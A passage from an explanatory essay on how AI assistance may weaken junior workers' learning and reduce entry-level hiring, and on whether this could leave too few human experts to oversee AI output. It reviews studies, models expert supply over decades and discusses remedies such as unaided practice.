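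The trial is also weak evidence about juniors. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. All participants were told to work as fast as possible and took the quiz straight afterwards, whereas an employee who expected to use the library for months would have more reason to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chatbots do, because people using agents spend less time thinking about what to ask, but they did not test this.

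A longer experiment did compare juniors with seniors. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A randomly chosen two-thirds could use an unreleased writing assistant from Google. Seniors had at least seven years' experience. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that AI improved the quality of patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days, and that juniors gained more than seniors.

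At the end of the three months, the lawyers had to correct an AI-generated patent draft full of errors without using AI, which is close to what an overseer does. Seniors who had worked with AI during that time scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that AI produced more high scores and more low scores among the juniors. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

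The evidence about juniors is thin, though. Only 24 did the final task, and only seven of those had worked without AI. A rough 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the juniors' estimate, so they could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost that much. Google also built the tool, ran and paid for the study, and employs six of its seven authors.

Juniors who used AI did about as well as those who spent the three months working in the usual way, so even taken at face value, the result does not show that AI stopped juniors from learning. If the skill gap widened, it was because the seniors improved. The wider spread among juniors could still be a problem for employers, because a firm that sees only AI-assisted drafts may not notice which juniors are falling behind.

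Juniors may also learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues routine questions, such as how to implement something or which library to use, because AI answered them. They still asked about the project's conventions, the business and the overall design. Most thought they learned less deeply from AI than from reading and trial and error. Fewer routine questions may save seniors time, but they also give seniors fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

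Juniors can lose practice through sensible choices. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that if an AI's advice is usually right, it makes sense to follow it each time, but someone who always follows it never gets the practice that builds expertise.

### Fewer entry jobs

Lichtinger points out that a trial that gives workers an AI tool cannot show whether their employer would have hired them at all. He describes his work with Hosseini Maasoum, first published in 2025, which used American résumés and job adverts. They found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment was largely unaffected. The fall came mainly from slower hiring rather than more people leaving. Lichtinger says a 2025 payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found similar patterns.

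The fall in junior jobs may also have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and many firms had overhired during the pandemic. Others moved work abroad or became more cautious about the economy. Employers can respond to any of these by pausing graduate recruitment, which cuts junior jobs without layoffs.

Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, such as a general slowdown. It doesn't remove the effect of interest rates if the adopters were mostly fast-growing firms that depended on cheap borrowing. But the adopters increasingly omitted tasks that AI can do from their adverts for junior jobs, which is hard to explain by interest rates. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, but we can't work out exactly how much from these comparisons.

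The total number of junior jobs may also have fallen by less than the comparison suggests. If adopters turn away young programmers who then find work at other firms, the gap between the two kinds of firm grows even though nobody is out of work. Those programmers may still become experts if their new employers give them similar work.

Figures on job cuts are less informative. *The Capability Transfer* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In each of the five months to July 2026, AI was the most common reason American employers gave for job cuts. They attributed 116,175 cuts to AI in the first seven months of the year. But total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025, and announced hiring was 37% higher. The count does not show how many of the lost jobs were junior, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales.

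There is less evidence about security jobs. Hack The Box argues that AI could reduce the supply of senior experts, because AI teams had their largest advantage on medium-difficulty challenges, the kind of work on which analysts traditionally develop judgement. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a hacking contest, which doesn't measure whom companies hire.

### How long a shortage would take to appear

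A simple model shows why hiring data might give little warning of a shortage of experts. If hiring stays steady for long enough, then

number of experts = juniors hired each year × share who become experts × length of an expert's career

Suppose a profession hires 1,000 juniors a year, 30% of them become experts after seven years of training, and experts work for another 20 years. It would have 6,000 experts (1,000 × 0.3 × 20). If employers cut hiring by 40%, that number would eventually fall to 3,600 (600 × 0.3 × 20). These figures are illustrative, and no study has found a cut of that size across a whole profession.

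| Years after the cut | New experts per year | Total experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 7 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 180 | 5,400 |
| 17 | 180 | 4,800 |
| 27 | 180 | 3,600 |

Nothing seems wrong for the first seven years, because the people finishing their training joined before the cut. In year 12, the profession still has 90% of its experts.

Recovery is just as slow. Suppose employers notice the shortfall in year 12 and immediately return to hiring 1,000 juniors a year. The number of experts keeps falling until it reaches 4,560 in year 19, when the first new recruits finish training. It stays there until year 27 and returns to 6,000 in year 39. Employers could speed up the recovery by hiring more than 1,000 juniors a year, if enough experts were free to train them.

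Weaker learning would have the same effect as less hiring. If employers kept hiring 1,000 juniors but only 18% became experts instead of 30%, the number of experts would again fall toward 3,600. If both happened, it would fall toward 2,160 (600 × 0.18 × 20).

The model probably overstates the harm from hiring cuts, because it assumes employers choose juniors at random. If employers can pick 600 applicants who include 240 of the 300 future experts, the number of experts falls only to 4,800. But identifying future experts may be getting harder, because AI could now have done most of an applicant's past work.

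Lost practice would cause trouble much sooner than a gap in hiring, because it makes existing experts worse rather than reducing their number. In the Polish study, within three months of AI's introduction, doctors working without it found 21% fewer adenomas than before. If the Norwegian result is a better guide, the loss could also be much quicker to reverse than a hiring gap.

### Why there may be no shortage

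AI could train experts faster. Riva and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 194 physics students learned more, in less time, from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a class built around active participation. In another experiment, ordinary AI tools raised students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. Students who asked AI to explain ideas kept more of the benefit than those who asked it to write for them.

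Two studies, one of writing and one of legal work, also found lasting benefits. *Coach not crutch* (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test the next day than those who practised without it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better in its later stages, even after losing access to AI. This fits the earlier finding that support workers kept some of their improvement during AI outages.

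A tool's design can determine whether it helps or harms learning. Riva and colleagues cite a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their grades during practice by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the harm. Employers usually buy AI to get work done, so the tools juniors use may be more like the unrestricted version.

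Most of these studies lasted from minutes to weeks. Learning to recognise a subtle flaw in a security system can take years, and nobody has tested whether a tutor that speeds up a physics lesson also speeds up that kind of learning.

Each expert could also oversee more work. If the number of experts falls from 6,000 to 3,600, each has to cover 67% more. AI might make this possible by sorting the simple cases from the difficult ones, but it also produces more work to check. If the work needing an expert's attention triples, each of the 3,600 has to cover five times as much as each of the 6,000 did. Experts who respond by checking faster will probably miss more.

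Finally, AI could take over the checking itself, so that demand for experts falls along with the supply. In the model, there is no shortage in year 27 if AI has replaced 40% of expert checking by then. This is quite possible, because AI has changed far more in the past seven years than most professions have, and someone who starts a seven-year training in December 2026 would not finish until December 2033.

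Employers have to decide now how many experts to train, without knowing how much expert checking they will need in the 2030s. Training too many wastes some salaries and some people's time, but if they train too few and AI still requires expert checking, the number of experts may take decades to recover. Continuing to train some people therefore seems like sensible insurance, even for someone who thinks AI will probably take over most of the checking.

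Individual employers have little reason to pay to train junior staff, because they can save money by cutting junior jobs and later hire experts trained by other firms, but if every firm does this, there will be no experts to hire.

### Keeping people in practice

Riva and colleagues suggest that people who are still learning should attempt a task before asking AI, and that employers should regularly measure what staff can do without it. They present these as proposals to test, and warn that making everyone attempt tasks first may just slow down people who already have the skill.

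Some evidence supports making people think before AI helps them. In a logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked AI for help more often when asking cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once the researchers took the AI away. The results also suggested that learning depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked. The paper recommends tools that encourage a first attempt, delay their help or give partial hints. But people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help, so the results do not prove that getting help caused people to learn less.

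Some practice without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it was introduced, an average of about 34 each, and still found fewer adenomas than before. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. People may also need to find out afterwards what they missed. For example, analysts could check a phishing agent by judging a random sample of emails without seeing its verdicts. This could give them practice, and also feedback if someone later told them which emails were malicious.

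Schools and professions could also delay the use of AI. Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds* reports that researchers recommended banning or strictly limiting AI for first-year law students, then training them to use it. But early use of AI improved later work in the law-student trial, which gives some reason to doubt that a complete ban is necessary.

Theoretical computer scientists are trying a different approach, asking people to show that they understand work they may have used AI to produce. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, lets both authors and reviewers use AI for its 2027 meeting, but requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

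The rule gives authors a reason to get an answer from AI and then work to understand it, as the highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did. But an author could read out an explanation that AI wrote, and only one author per paper has to appear. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but the questioning would take more of the experts' time.
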